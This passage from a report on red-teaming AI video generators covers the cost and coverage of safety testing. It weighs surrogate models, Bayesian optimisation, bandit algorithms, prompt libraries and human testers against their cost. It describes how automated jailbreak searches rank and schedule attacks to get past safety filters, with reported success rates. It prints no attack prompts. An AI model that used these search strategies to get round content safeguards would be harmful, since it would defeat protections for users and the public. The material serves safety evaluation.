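Testers still need full videos to find harms that cheaper tests tend to miss, such as those that depend on a sequence of actions. But a tester can afford to write far more prompts than they can afford to turn into clips. At half a cent each, 40 prompts for one test goal cost 20 cents, while generating a clip from each on Veo 3.1 would cost $64. If the budget allows ten clips per goal, the result depends on which ten prompts the tester picks.

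*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes a method for text and text-to-image models that uses the results so far to predict which untested prompts will cause failures, and tries those first. Earlier methods ran every prompt in a prepared set, which a tester with a limited number of queries can't do.

### Ranking prompts with a surrogate model

A surrogate model is a small model that learns from past attempts to predict which new prompts will lead to failures. The software first converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. The surrogate uses these embeddings to score every new prompt, and the tester generates clips for the highest-scoring prompts first.

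*TempQ-Jail* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 40 candidates for each of 70 goals and allowed ten queries per goal. The method reached 65.4% of the goals, 4.0 percentage points more than the best of six rivals, and cut the average number of queries from 6.8 to 6.3. Training the surrogate took 450 earlier queries, so at half a query saved per goal, the method would need about 900 goals to save as many queries as the training used.

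The averages count an unsolved goal as 11 queries, although the search stops at ten. Without the extra query, the saving is slightly smaller and the surrogate breaks even at about 1,000 goals. The rival methods also used different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking. When Fang and colleagues removed the surrogate's estimates from their own system, the average rose to 7.0 queries, which would put the break-even point at about 640 goals. All of these break-even points are well above the 390 goals in the campaign by He and colleagues.

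The evidence is also weak. With 70 goals, four percentage points is about three goals, which could easily be chance. The test used one open model, CogVideoX-5B, to generate 17-frame clips at 480 × 480 pixels in 20 denoising steps. It used one fixed seed, so some of the prompts that ranked well may have worked only with that seed.

A surrogate is more worthwhile when the training data already exist. A team that has logged 3,000 attempts from earlier campaigns can train one for almost nothing. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2026) trained a surrogate on other models' past results to find questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash would answer wrongly. The surrogate was a Gaussian process, which predicts a score for each new input from the scores of similar inputs and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. On general-knowledge reasoning questions, Gemini answered 48.0% of the surrogate's picks wrongly,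 compared with 17.3% of random picks. The surrogate found the first failure after an average of 3 questions, compared with 9.3 for random picks.

These were wrong answers, not harmful videos. Past data also help only if they come from models that behave similarly. Huang and colleagues used the surrogate to estimate a model's overall error rate as well, and including data from dissimilar models made the estimate up to 100 times less accurate. Their software therefore gives no estimate if it finds fewer than three similar models. In a preliminary test, however, safety data about text helped with images, halving the error of an estimate based on 15 samples.

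Before relying on old data for a new video model, a tester can generate clips from 50 random candidate prompts, for $80 on Veo 3.1, and check whether the prompts that the surrogate ranked higher failed more often. This works only if failures are fairly common. With a 20% failure rate, 50 clips contain about ten failures, which is enough to detect a useless ranking but too few to measure precisely how well a good ranking predicts failures.

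### A rule for picking the next clip

Unlike a fixed ranking, Bayesian optimisation uses what the tester learns during the campaign, updating the ranking after every result. The software fits the surrogate to all the attempts so far, uses an acquisition rule to pick the next candidate, generates and scores that clip, and repeats.

One such rule picks the candidate with the highest expected improvement per dollar. The improvement is the amount by which a clip beats the best score so far, or zero if it doesn't beat it. Suppose that the surrogate predicts a score with mean μ and standard deviation σ, that the prediction follows a normal distribution, and that the best score so far is b. Then:

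**expected improvement = (μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − b)/σ**

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. The first part of the formula rewards a high prediction and the second rewards uncertainty.

The next table applies the rule to five hypothetical candidates for one test goal. The judge scores each clip from 0 to 100 on how fully it shows the forbidden content, and the best clip so far scored 50.

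| Candidate | Predicted score (μ) | Uncertainty (σ) | Price | Expected improvement | Improvement per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 5 | $1.60 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| B | 45 | 25 | $1.60 | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| C | 40 | 10 | $0.80 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| D | 58 | 10 | $3.20 | 9.2 | 2.9 |
| E | 20 | 10 | $0.80 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The tester should generate B next, even though its predicted score is lower than the best so far. The surrogate's predictions for prompts like B are very uncertain, so the clip could score much higher than predicted. D has the highest predicted score and the largest expected improvement, but it costs twice as much as B. C and E are cheap but very unlikely to score above 50.

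### When to stop

*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) pairs this rule with a stopping condition. The search ends when no remaining candidate's expected improvement is worth its price. To apply the condition, the tester has to put a dollar value on each point of improvement. At $0.50 per point, B's expected improvement is worth $3.84 and the clip costs $1.60, so the search continues.

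If B scores 65 and the other predictions stay the same, D's expected improvement falls to 1.4 points, worth about $0.71, and D costs $3.20. The others are worth a few cents at most, so the tester spends the money on another goal instead. If B had scored 30, the best score would still be 50, and A would be next, with an expected improvement worth $2.71 for $1.60.

Xie and colleagues proved that, if the surrogate's assumptions hold, following both rules is on average no worse than stopping after the first attempt. They found that many other combinations of rules fail to meet even this modest guarantee in practice. Common practices, such as stopping after a fixed number of rounds without progress, can end a search too early or waste money. Their experiments covered tasks such as tuning machine-learning models, so the rules still need testing in red teaming.

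The stopping rule comes from the Pandora's box problem, in which each closed box contains an unknown reward and costs something to open. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) explains how to give each box a fair value based on its possible rewards and the cost of opening it. The best policy is to open boxes in descending order of fair value and stop when the best reward found exceeds the fair value of every closed box. This policy is optimal only if opening one box gives no information about the others, but similar prompts often fail together.

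*Beyond Prompt Imitation* (Ding, Cao et al., 2026) applied the idea to video quality. A small generator imitated a target clip, using guidance that ranged from a caption to a depth map of every frame. The rule determined which version to generate next and when to stop. It generated an average of 1.27 clips per target with an accurate scorer and up to 1.63 with unreliable ones, because the search continued when the first clip was rated too low. The final quality hardly changed, since the choice of clips depended mainly on predictions made in advance. For a method that generated all 13 versions and kept the one with the highest score, the share of the gap to the target that it closed fell from 76.6% to 14.3% with the worst scorer.

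A red-teaming judge that misses failures wastes money in the same way. If a share p of clips fail and the judge detects a share r of those failures, the search needs an average of 1/(p × r) clips. At a 10% failure rate, that is ten clips with a perfect judge and about 17 with a judge that has 60% recall, a difference of about $11 per goal on Veo 3.1. A false alarm ends the search on a harmless clip. If the judge with 60% recall also flags 3% of harmless clips, about 31% of its searches end that way.

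In Ding and colleagues' tests, their rule beat the best fixed choice by at most 1.3 percentage points when the options cost about the same. When prices differed widely, it gained 11.1 points at one budget but about three points or less at the others. A campaign in which every clip costs $1.60 can therefore use a plain ranking and a simple limit on attempts per goal. The acquisition rule matters more when the candidates include both short clips and long sessions.

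### Dividing the budget between groups of prompts

Predicting the result of each prompt is hard with little data. It can be easier to learn which groups of prompts cause failures, using a bandit algorithm. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler has to find the machine that pays best while paying for every pull. In red teaming, each machine corresponds to a harm category or a method of writing prompts.

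*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) used Thompson sampling to divide text and agent tests among 12 risk categories. For each category, the software draws a random number from a Beta distribution with parameters f + 1 and n − f + 1, where f is the number of failures in n tests, and it then tests the category with the highest draw. A category with a high failure rate usually draws a high number, but one with few tests sometimes does too, because its failure rate is still uncertain.

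Suppose one category has produced three failures in ten clips and another none in two. The second still has a 33% chance of drawing the higher failure rate. After 20 clips without a failure, that chance falls below 1%, so the algorithm almost stops testing the category. The category may still be unsafe, because those 20 clips only put its failure rate below about 14%, with 95% confidence.

Bandits also need enough attempts to learn from. *Red-Bandit* (2025), which chooses among styles of text attack, beat an existing method only when the budget allowed enough exploration. If 60 clips are divided equally among 12 categories, each category gets five. For a category with a 10% failure rate, there is a 59% chance that none of the five clips produces a failure. At that scale, dividing the clips equally is better. *RedTWIZ* (2025), which describes an entry in a red-teaming competition with a limited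 number of interactions, compares rotating equally through strategies with rules that favour successful ones. One of these rules adds a bonus to each strategy's observed success rate, with a larger bonus for strategies that have had fewer tests.

Updating on new results matters most when the target has changed since the tester collected the data. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* ranked 30 existing text attacks by past success and tried the top five on each goal. These achieved 77% of the goals on GPT-5.2 without an added defence, but 19% with a safety filter. With the filter, the top-ranked attack dropped out of the top ten and the seventh-ranked became the best. Thompson sampling, which learned from results against the filter, raised the success rate to 25.4%. Adding a language model that matched attacks to goals raised it to 34.6%.

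Feedback during a campaign can also make up for a lack of past data. On GPT-5.2 without the filter, trying the attacks in random order achieved 19% of goals, while Thompson sampling with no past data achieved 64%. But across the study's tests, Thompson sampling's results varied by 2 to 8 percentage points depending on the order of the goals, so a small difference between two such campaigns may be due to that order alone.

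These methods can find only the failures that the attacker model writes prompts for. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models as attackers against Kimi K2.6, and the average share of tests that found a failure ranged from 13% to 58%. The choice of attacker explained about 74% of the variation in the results, and the choice of judge about 6%. A planner should therefore try a better attacker model before building an elaborate ranking.

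### The pull towards known failures

The main weakness of all these methods is that they rank prompts by their resemblance to past successes, so they spend the budget on known kinds of failure. The tester generates clips from the prompts that the surrogate scores highly, and the results reinforce the same pattern. The surrogate gets no evidence about the prompts it ranked low, so its errors on them go uncorrected.

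In practice, automated searches for failures have favored similar tests. In Zhang and colleagues' agent tests, the registration of malicious tools accounted for the largest share of both the budget and the failures. After discovering this weakness, the software spent more of its remaining tests on variants of it. Huang and colleagues' surrogate found nearly three times as many failures as random selection, but its inputs were less varied, scoring 0.71 on a measure of diversity compared with 1.00 for the random ones.

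Fang and colleagues' ranking also favoured some sources of prompts over others. Prompts from a generic writing method made up 25% of the candidates but only 8% of the top five. After five queries per goal, the system had the highest overall success rate but trailed the best rival in three of six harm categories. For gore, it succeeded on 27% of goals, compared with 41% for the best rival.

Reserving some clips for variety means finding fewer known failures in exchange for a chance of finding new kinds. Suppose that, of 1,000 candidate prompts, 200 resemble a known failure and 100 belong to a kind that nobody has seen. In both groups, 20% of the prompts would cause a failure, and the other 700 prompts are harmless. The surrogate ranks the familiar group first. A tester who generates 200 clips by following the ranking finds 40 failures, all of the known kind. If the tester instead uses the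 ranking for 160 clips and picks 40 prompts at random from the 800 unfamiliar ones, they find about 32 known failures and have a 64% chance of finding the new kind. This is a good trade for most developers, because the first few known failures usually provide enough information for a fix.

*AutoODD* (2025) supports keeping a fixed reserve. It used a language model to choose most tests and a Gaussian process to choose the remaining fixed share. This method found many more failures than letting the language model choose when to use the Gaussian process, especially when the kinds of failure were unrelated.

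Another option is to divide the prompts into topics and use a bandit algorithm to choose among them. When Huang and colleagues used this method to write new reasoning questions, their diversity score rose from 0.71 to 0.74, but the share of questions that caused failures fell from 40.3% to 26.0%. On maths questions, the diversity score stayed the same and the failure rate rose slightly, from 27.7% to 31.3%. The effect on the failure rate therefore depends on the material, and a pilot can measure it.

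Testers can also give repeated failures a lower value in the stopping rule. Suppose a new kind of failure is worth $50 to the developer and another example of a known kind is worth $2. A $1.60 clip is then worth generating if it has at least a 3.2% chance of revealing a new kind, but a clip that could only repeat a known kind needs at least an 80% chance of doing so.

Repeats have some value because several examples can reveal a shared cause. *ATLAS-AL* (2026) searched for whole groups of errors in image classifiers, using 650 queries per experiment. In one group, the classifier mistook stingrays for great white sharks, and every image showed open ocean. A single example wouldn't have shown that the background was probably responsible. It may therefore be worth generating ten clips around an important failure, but it is rarely worth generating a hundred.

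### Rerunning past failures

A developer can keep a library of prompts that have already caused failures and rerun them after every update, instead of searching for failures again each time. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of important cases and past failures that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change. Running 200 prompts with four seeds each produces 800 clips, which cost $1,280 on Veo 3.1. The test needs no attacker model or surrogate, and the developer can generate all the clips in parallel.

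Rerunning such a library, like replaying a voice session, shows whether an old failure has returned, for example after a developer retrains a model or replaces a filter. But some prompts are in the library because of a lucky seed, so the success rate will usually fall on a rerun even if the model hasn't changed. To avoid mistaking this for progress, the tester should also run the library on the old version with new seeds. This doubles the cost to $2,560, but the old version's results can be the baseline for later comparisons.

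Libraries become less useful as developers fix the failures they know about. Wallace and colleagues found that their trained attacker succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. A fix may also cover only the exact prompts in the library. When Zhang and colleagues replayed stored prompts on Kimi K2.6, they found failures in 0% to 5.5% of cases, depending on the judge. Searches that adapted those prompts found failures in 8% to 77%, depending on the attacker and the judge. These searches concentrated on weak areas, so the two ranges aren't directly comparable, but they show that a model can pass a replay and still fail on adapted prompts.

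The other reason is that users' methods change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) modeled which jailbreak prompts people used during 2023, based on votes on a website that collected them. Different prompts dominated at different times, so a library from January would have poorly represented the attacks in December.

Adding new attacks makes a library more effective. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) reached a success rate of 75% on an older Llama model with a library of human-designed attacks, and at least 82% after adding attacks proposed by its own software. A developer can keep one part of the library fixed to compare model versions and regularly replace another part. Each entry should record the goal and the harmful behaviour as well as the prompt, so that an attacker model can write new variants when the original stops working.

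### People and automated search

Studies that compare manual and automated red teaming mostly report success rates. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed users' attempts at red-teaming challenges. Users succeeded in 76.9% of cases with purely automated methods, 63.1% with a mixture and 47.6% by hand. Only 3–5% of users automated anything, and they may have been more skilled than the rest, so automation may explain only part of the gap. As *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out, human skill varies widely and automated methods often make far more attempts, so success rates are hard to compare.

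None of these comparisons gives the cost of finding a distinct failure, but the cost per attempt is easy to estimate. If a person paid $30 an hour needs three minutes to write a prompt and judge the result, and works on other prompts while the clip is generating, the labor costs $1.50 per attempt.

| Target | Automated attempt | Human attempt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 (text) | $0.03 | $1.52 | 49 |
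| Veo 3.1 (8-second clip) | $1.62 | $3.10 | 1.9 |
| Seedance 2.5 (8-second clip) | $5.46 | $6.94 | 1.3 |

To match the software's cost per failure, a person has to succeed 49 times as often per attempt on text, but only about twice as often on Veo 3.1. An outside expert who charges $150 an hour costs $9.10 per attempt on Veo 3.1 and has to succeed 5.6 times as often as the software. Human testers are therefore much more competitive on expensive video models than on text, although software can make more attempts in a day.

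People may do even better when the planner counts kinds of failure instead of individual failures. Suppose that $1,000 of automated search finds 60 failures of five kinds, and the same money spent on human testers finds 25 failures of ten kinds. The software is cheaper per failure (about $17 compared with $40) but twice as expensive per kind ($200 compared with $100). These numbers are invented, and a planner would need a pilot to measure the real ones. There is some support for the idea that people find new kinds of failure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes manual red teaming as critical for finding new vulnerabilities. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which covers safety filters for text models, concludes that regular human testing must complement synthetic tests. During development and human testing, its team found software bugs that let attacks through regardless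 of how good the filters were.

Bounty programmes pay outsiders for each failure they report. The company pays nothing for unsuccessful attempts, but it has to review every report, including duplicates and false alarms. The cost is:

**cost per distinct failure = reward + reports per accepted failure × cost of reviewing a report**

If the reward is $500, testers submit 20 reports for each new failure, and each report takes 15 minutes to review at $30 an hour, then each distinct failure costs $650. Clear instructions can reduce the number of useless reports. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that giving testers sample questions and scoring rubrics made them more efficient and made their reports easier to evaluate.

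*From Seed to Harvest* (2025), a study of text-to-image models, notes that human red teaming is labour-intensive and describes hybrid methods that combine it with automation. For video, human testers could spend the first part of the budget looking for new kinds of failure. An attacker model could then write variants of what they find, and a surrogate could choose which variants to turn into clips.

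## Checking what a test campaign covered

To judge a finished campaign, a reader needs to know how many clips tested each kind of harm under each condition of use. The total number of clips does not show which failures the campaign could have found. For example, if nearly all of a campaign's ten thousand clips came from short English prompts about violence, those clips give no information about how the model handles uploaded photographs or prompts in Tamil.

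### The coverage table

Suppose a developer's policy has 14 harm categories, as many as T2VSafetyBench. The product accepts four types of input: text alone, text with an uploaded image, text with uploaded footage, and text with the stored likeness of a real person. The developer wants to cover ten languages and three clip lengths. A table with one cell for each combination has:

**14 × 4 × 10 × 3 = 1,680 cells**

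A few cells from a hypothetical campaign might look like this:

| Cell | Clips | Failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore, text, 5 seconds, English | 300 | 0 | 1% |
| Gore, uploaded image, 5 seconds, English | 60 | 0 | 5% |
| Gore, text, 20 seconds, English | 20 | 1 | 22% |
| Gore, text, 5 seconds, Tamil | 0 | – | None |
| Gore, uploaded footage, 5 seconds, English | Not offered | – | – |

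The bounds are at 95% confidence and assume that every clip used a different prompt. The last two rows need different labels, since the Tamil cell is a gap in the testing and the footage cell is empty because the product doesn't accept footage.

By the rule of three, a 1% upper bound on the failure rate requires 300 clips without a failure, so testing every cell in the table to that standard takes 504,000 clips. Delavande and colleagues measured 1,875 GPU-seconds per clip for Wan2.1-14B. At that rate, generating the clips would take 262,500 GPU-hours, or 109 days on a hundred GPUs. The 16 configurations that Wang measured range from six to 714 GPU-seconds per clip. The next table gives the cost of generation alone, and includes one hosted distilled model from the price list by Tam and colleagues, at $0.04 per second.

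| Generator | Cost per clip | 504,000 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Wang's cheapest configuration | $0.0025 | $1,260 |
| Wang's most expensive configuration | $0.2975 | $149,940 |
| LTX Video 13B Distilled, hosted, 8 seconds | $0.32 | $161,280 |
| Veo 3.1, 8 seconds | $1.60 | $806,400 |
| Wan2.1-14B, default code | $1.10–$4.10 | $567,000–$2,079,000 |
| Seedance 2.5, 8 seconds | $5.44 | $2,741,760 |

The clips differ in length and resolution, but those differences are small compared with the price range of more than 2,000 to 1. Completing the table is realistic for a distilled open model, but most testers of a leading closed model could not afford it.

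With the cheapest generator, the other costs are larger than the cost of the video. Writing 504,000 prompts at half a cent each costs $2,520, and judging the clips at 1.5 cents each costs $7,560. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless clips, people have to watch about 15,000 false alarms at $0.75 each, which adds $11,300.

These prices also apply only if every clip has the same length. If the three lengths are 5, 10 and 20 seconds, a clip from a service that charges by the second costs on average 2.3 times as much as a five-second clip. On rented GPUs, the cost of a Wan2.1 clip more than triples each time its length doubles, so the average is over five times the cost of a five-second clip.

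Even 1,680 clean cells would not show that every cell has a failure rate below 1%. A cell with a true rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of producing 300 clean clips, so if all the cells failed at that rate, about 84 would look clean. To claim with 95% confidence that every cell is below 1%, a tester needs about 1,040 clean clips in each, or 1.7 million in total. A campaign of 10,000 clips spread evenly over the table has about six per cell. If all six are clean, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate in that cell is below about 39%.

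### Merging cells

Testers who can't afford to fill every cell in the table have to merge some. Merging the ten languages leaves 168 cells, each of which could contain 30 clips from each language. If all 300 clips in a merged cell are clean, the average failure rate across the languages is below 1%.

The average can hide a serious weakness. If the model fails on 10% of Tamil prompts and never in the other nine languages, the average is 1%. At that 10% rate, the 30 Tamil clips still have a 4% chance of all being clean, so a clean result does little to rule out rates below 10%. Merging conditions therefore assumes either that they have similar failure rates or that only the average matters. An equal mix of languages also gives the wrong average for a product whose users mostly write in English, unless the tester weights the results by use.

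Software engineers use a different shortcut called pairwise testing, which covers every pair of conditions but not every combination. Here it takes 140 cells, because each of the 14 harms must be tested in each of the ten languages, and the tester can cover the remaining pairs by varying the input type and length across those cells. Such a campaign could find a failure that depends on two conditions, such as gore requested in Tamil, but could miss one that also requires a third, such as an uploaded photograph.

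| Design | Cells | Clips at 300 per cell | Cost on Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 1,680 | 504,000 | $806,400 |
| Languages merged | 168 | 50,400 | $80,640 |
| Every pair of conditions | 140 | 42,000 | $67,200 |
| Languages and lengths merged | 56 | 16,800 | $26,880 |
| Harm categories only | 14 | 4,200 | $6,720 |

A pilot can show when cells should not be merged. If 12 of 60 clips fail in one language and 3 of 60 in another, the difference is unlikely to be chance, and the two languages need separate cells. The check is much weaker for rare failures. Two languages with no failures in 60 clips each could still have quite different failure rates, because either rate could be as high as 5%. It is therefore safer to merge cells for minor harms and keep them separate for the most serious ones.

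### The cells most often empty

Long videos are an obvious gap in coverage because they are expensive to make. *VGI-Bench*, the visual-reasoning test from August 2026, kept its tasks short enough for the five to ten seconds that current models typically generate. To get a one-minute video, a tester usually has to extend a clip or join several, and a minute from Veo 3.1 costs $12. Filling one cell with 300 of these videos costs $3,600, and doing this for 14 harms costs $50,400. Short clips are a poor substitute because they miss harm that starts later in a video.

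*VGI-Bench* offers a way to limit the computation needed to judge long clips. Its judge first samples four frames per second and marks the intervals that may contain a violation. It then examines those intervals at eight frames per second, in overlapping windows of ten frames. For a one-minute video, the first pass uses 240 frames instead of 480, and only the marked intervals need the second pass. The judge can still miss a violation that falls between frames in the first pass.

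Test campaigns can easily leave out harm that arises only from sound and picture together, because most policies list harms by subject. In *Creating with Sora safely*, OpenAI describes checking multiple video frames and audio transcripts, and says that sound "raises the bar for safety" and that perfect protection is difficult. Transcripts leave out tone and music, and automatic judges often miss such combined harm.

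The law can also depend on picture and sound together. Two new British offences concerning pornographic images, in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, refer to what a reasonable person would think after considering the picture and any associated sound or information. Neither offence was in force in late August 2026. A judge model that receives only frames could not apply such a rule. A campaign therefore needs a separate row for combined harm, with prompts whose picture and sound are each harmless alone.

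The cells for uploaded images and footage can be empty at first, then need urgent testing when a developer adds a feature. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) explains that Sora 2, a video generator with sound, launched without video uploads and with restrictions on photographs of realistic people. At that point, "not offered" was the correct mark for the footage cells. If a developer later allows such uploads, the earlier results do not cover them. The tester has to vary the uploads as well as the prompts, because 300 prompts applied to one photograph mostly test how the model handles that photograph.

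A person's likeness can make otherwise acceptable content harmful. OpenAI reports separate results for sexual content with and without a likeness, but not for violence, extremism or political persuasion. Impersonation is especially hard to score because an invented speech might be obvious satire in one setting and fraud in another. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers cannot easily detect some deceptive content. Testers need adults who agree to the use of their faces and voices for each kind of content. Ten volunteers with 30 clips each are a better sample than one volunteer with 300, but the sample is still small if the product treats some faces differently from others.

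The judge is less reliable in less common languages. Its agreement with people was lower in the South Asian study described at the start, so when it finds no harmful content, it may have misunderstood the dialogue. The Sora 2 card contains no results by language. A developer can begin by translating the same 300 prompts into every language and running them through the input filter, which is cheap because it requires no video generation. If the filter blocks 90% of the English prompts and 50% of the Tamil ones, the tester should generate full clips from the Tamil prompts that passed. This method doesn't test whether a harmless request in one language can lead the generator to produce harmful dialogue in another.

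Finally, some harms fit no category on the list. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six red-teaming exercises and found that people with limited time often returned to the same area because it easily produced harmful outputs. Attacker models were similarly limited because the classifiers that scored them had learned only certain types of offensive reply. A campaign can reserve some sessions for people to look for anything objectionable and record it under "other".

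The failures already found give a rough estimate of the chance that the next one will be a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method, divides the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once by the total number of failures. If a campaign has 60 confirmed failures and nine kinds appeared only once, the chance is about 15%. The estimate applies only if the same search continues. A different attacker, or a person with different experience, could find kinds that this search never would.

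### Content that testers may not lawfully generate

Some cells must stay empty because producing the content is a crime, even for safety testers. The clearest case is child sexual abuse material. The British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (May 2026) confirms that creating, possessing or distributing it is illegal in Britain, whether or not AI generated it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2025), a charity that works against such material online, explained that testers risked committing an offence if they inadvertently created criminal images.

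Britain is building a legal route for this testing. The Crime and Policing Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), but only parts of it are in force. Section 111, which took effect on 29 June, lets the Secretary of State make regulations creating a defence for people the minister has authorised to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material.

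Under this power, an organisation can test only after the government has made regulations and the organisation has then received its own authorisation. In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a Home Office minister explains that Parliament must approve the regulations and that strict conditions will apply. There is no public sign so far that the government has made the regulations. Testers should assume that the defence is not yet available and take legal advice before any work in this area.

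Regulations under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* may attach conditions to an authorisation, impose fees, and make a breach of those conditions a criminal offence punishable by a fine. The Secretary of State may also suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The defence can extend beyond child abuse material to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*), so the legal limits also affect tests of sexual content that use a real adult's likeness. A British defence would not protect a tester from prosecution under another country's law.

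Without an authorisation, a developer can still test some safeguards separately on lawful material. It can check that its filters remove known illegal files from training data, that its sexual-content classifier works on lawful adult material, and that its age classifier works on ordinary pictures of people. These tests do not measure how the whole product responds to a prohibited request. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* introduces a protocol of practical steps for developers and hosting services, which the institute published with Thorn, a child-safety organisation.

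An automated search could also produce illegal material by accident. To reduce that risk, testers should exclude the prohibited category from the attacker model's goals, screen every prompt before generation, and agree with lawyers in advance on what happens if the generator produces illegal material anyway. The coverage table should label these cells "not lawfully testable", because a zero in the failure column would suggest that someone had run the test. It should list the component tests separately.

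### Auditing the rejected prompts

A coverage table can also overstate coverage if it counts prompts that never became full videos. In the earlier funnel, screening with a text score and a small clip left only 100 of 10,000 prompts for the full generator. To estimate what the funnel missed, the tester runs a random 300 of the 9,900 rejected prompts in full.

If none of the 300 fails, the failure rate among the rejected prompts is below about 1%:

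**3/300 × 9,900 = 99**

Up to about 99 of the rejected prompts could therefore have produced failures if the tester had run each one once. If one of the 300 fails, this upper limit rises to about 155. The audit costs $485 on Veo 3.1, including judging, slightly more than the $451 for the funnel itself.

An audit of rejected prompts can come back clean even when the funnel has missed half the failures. In the first version of the funnel example, 100 of the 10,000 prompts would produce failures, and the funnel rejected 51 of them. A random audit of 300 rejected prompts would have a 21% chance of finding none of those 51.

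Reducing the ceiling to ten failures requires auditing about 2,600 prompts, more than a quarter of the rejects, for about $4,200. Few testers will want to spend nine times the price of the funnel on checking it. A 300-clip audit is more useful if the tester divides the clips by reason for rejection and type of harm. The text stage rejected 9,000 prompts and the small-clip stage another 900, so a simple random sample of 300 contains only about 27 from the second group, even though those prompts looked suspicious enough to pass the text stage. Taking 100 from that group and 200 from the first gives a useful result for both, provided that the tester weights each group by its size when combining the results.

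The calculation also counts failures on a single seed. If a dangerous prompt causes a failure only one time in five, 99 expected failures correspond to 495 such prompts. If the judge detects only 65% of real failures, the upper bound on failures rises from 99 to about 152.

### What developers publish

The *Sora 2 System Card* is more than a year old, but it shows how much an outsider can learn from a developer's own account. OpenAI collected "thousands of adversarial prompts" through red teaming and ran them on a "helpful-only" version of the generator, one without the usual safety training. It then graded the outputs and turned them into an automated test of the product's filters, which scan frames, captions and audio transcripts.

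| Category | Unsafe content blocked | Harmless content allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Sexual content, with a likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Sexual content, no likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |

Publishing both columns is good practice, because a filter that blocked every video would score 100% in the first and 0% in the second. Once OpenAI has generated and graded the clips, it can also test each new version of the filters on them without paying for more video, but the clips become less representative when the generator changes.

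The 95.1% for violence in the first column means that the output filters missed about 5% of unsafe material. That isn't the share of violent requests that produce a harmful video, which also depends on how many prompts pass the input filter and how many of those the generator turns into harmful clips. If 20% of prompts pass and half of those produce harmful clips, then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.049, or about 0.5%, of violent requests end in a harmful video that the user can see. The 20% and the half are invented, and the card doesn't give real figures for either.

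Readers also can't calculate the uncertainty without the number of clips in each row. The 95% confidence interval for the violence result would be about 94% to 96% if it came from 1,000 unsafe clips, but about 89% to 98% if it came from 100. In the second case, the differences between most categories could be due to chance.

The published categories also cover less than the red teaming did. OpenAI asked its outside testers to examine wrongdoing, youth safety and uploads too, but the results have no rows for these. The next table compares the card with the seed study on LTX-Video by Cao, Guo and colleagues.

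| Item | OpenAI on Sora 2 | Cao, Guo and colleagues on LTX-Video |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | "Thousands" of prompts | 123 goals, 492 held-out clips per method |
| Seeds | Not given | Four held-out seeds per prompt |
| Judge | Not named | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Human review | Outside testers, number not given | 110 people rated 125 clips |
| Safeguards tested | The product's own filters | A keyword filter and a frame filter |
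| Results by language or length | None | None |

OpenAI tested the safeguards that customers would encounter, but gives too little detail for anyone to repeat the test. The researchers give far more detail, but they tested a weaker target with simple filters. Of the other accounts discussed earlier, Runway's gives no failure rates, while OpenAI's card for GPT-Live-1 at least separates real users' audio from synthetic speech.

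When cost limits an evaluation, a developer can at least disclose the limit. *VGI-Bench* ran only half of its 810 instances to save money, chose that half with a fixed random seed, and compared the results with those from the full set. This is a good model for disclosure, although the benchmark measures reasoning, where a smaller sample matters less. The half sample leaves about 15 instances per task. In a safety test, 15 clips without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 18%, with 95% confidence.

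Cost can also leave gaps in coverage that are harder to notice. In VidRouteBench, Wang generated clips for 1,625 prompts with the cheaper configurations but ran all 16 configurations on only 899. A safety campaign that followed the same pattern would have the least evidence about the most expensive model, which may be the most capable of producing convincing harmful video.

### Red teaming as reassurance

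Critics argue that developers use red teaming to reassure the public without measuring anything. Feffer and colleagues wrote that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", meaning visible precautions that do little for safety. They found no agreed definition of red teaming and no standard for reporting it. Developers had published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases they reviewed, and a full set of attacks in one. Public comments to a US standards agency gave them the impression that talk of red teaming did more to calm regulators than to solve the problem.

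The criticism applies well to the statement that a company "red-teamed" its video model. Those words are equally true of 50 clips and 500,000.

Defenders of red teaming usually reply that its purpose is to find failures, which doesn't require representative coverage. OpenAI used its testers' findings to adjust Sora 2's prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds, and those changes can be worthwhile even if nobody knows the overall failure rate. Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private. They also cite an older warning from computer security that red teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may make people less willing to share weaknesses they know about.

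Both positions are reasonable, because they concern different uses of the same work. A search that finds ten failures is worth its cost to the engineers who fix them. It does not support a public claim that failures are rare, because that claim requires a random sample, a known number of clips and a judge whose errors have been measured. A developer that wants both to find failures and to claim they are rare has to pay for both kinds of test.

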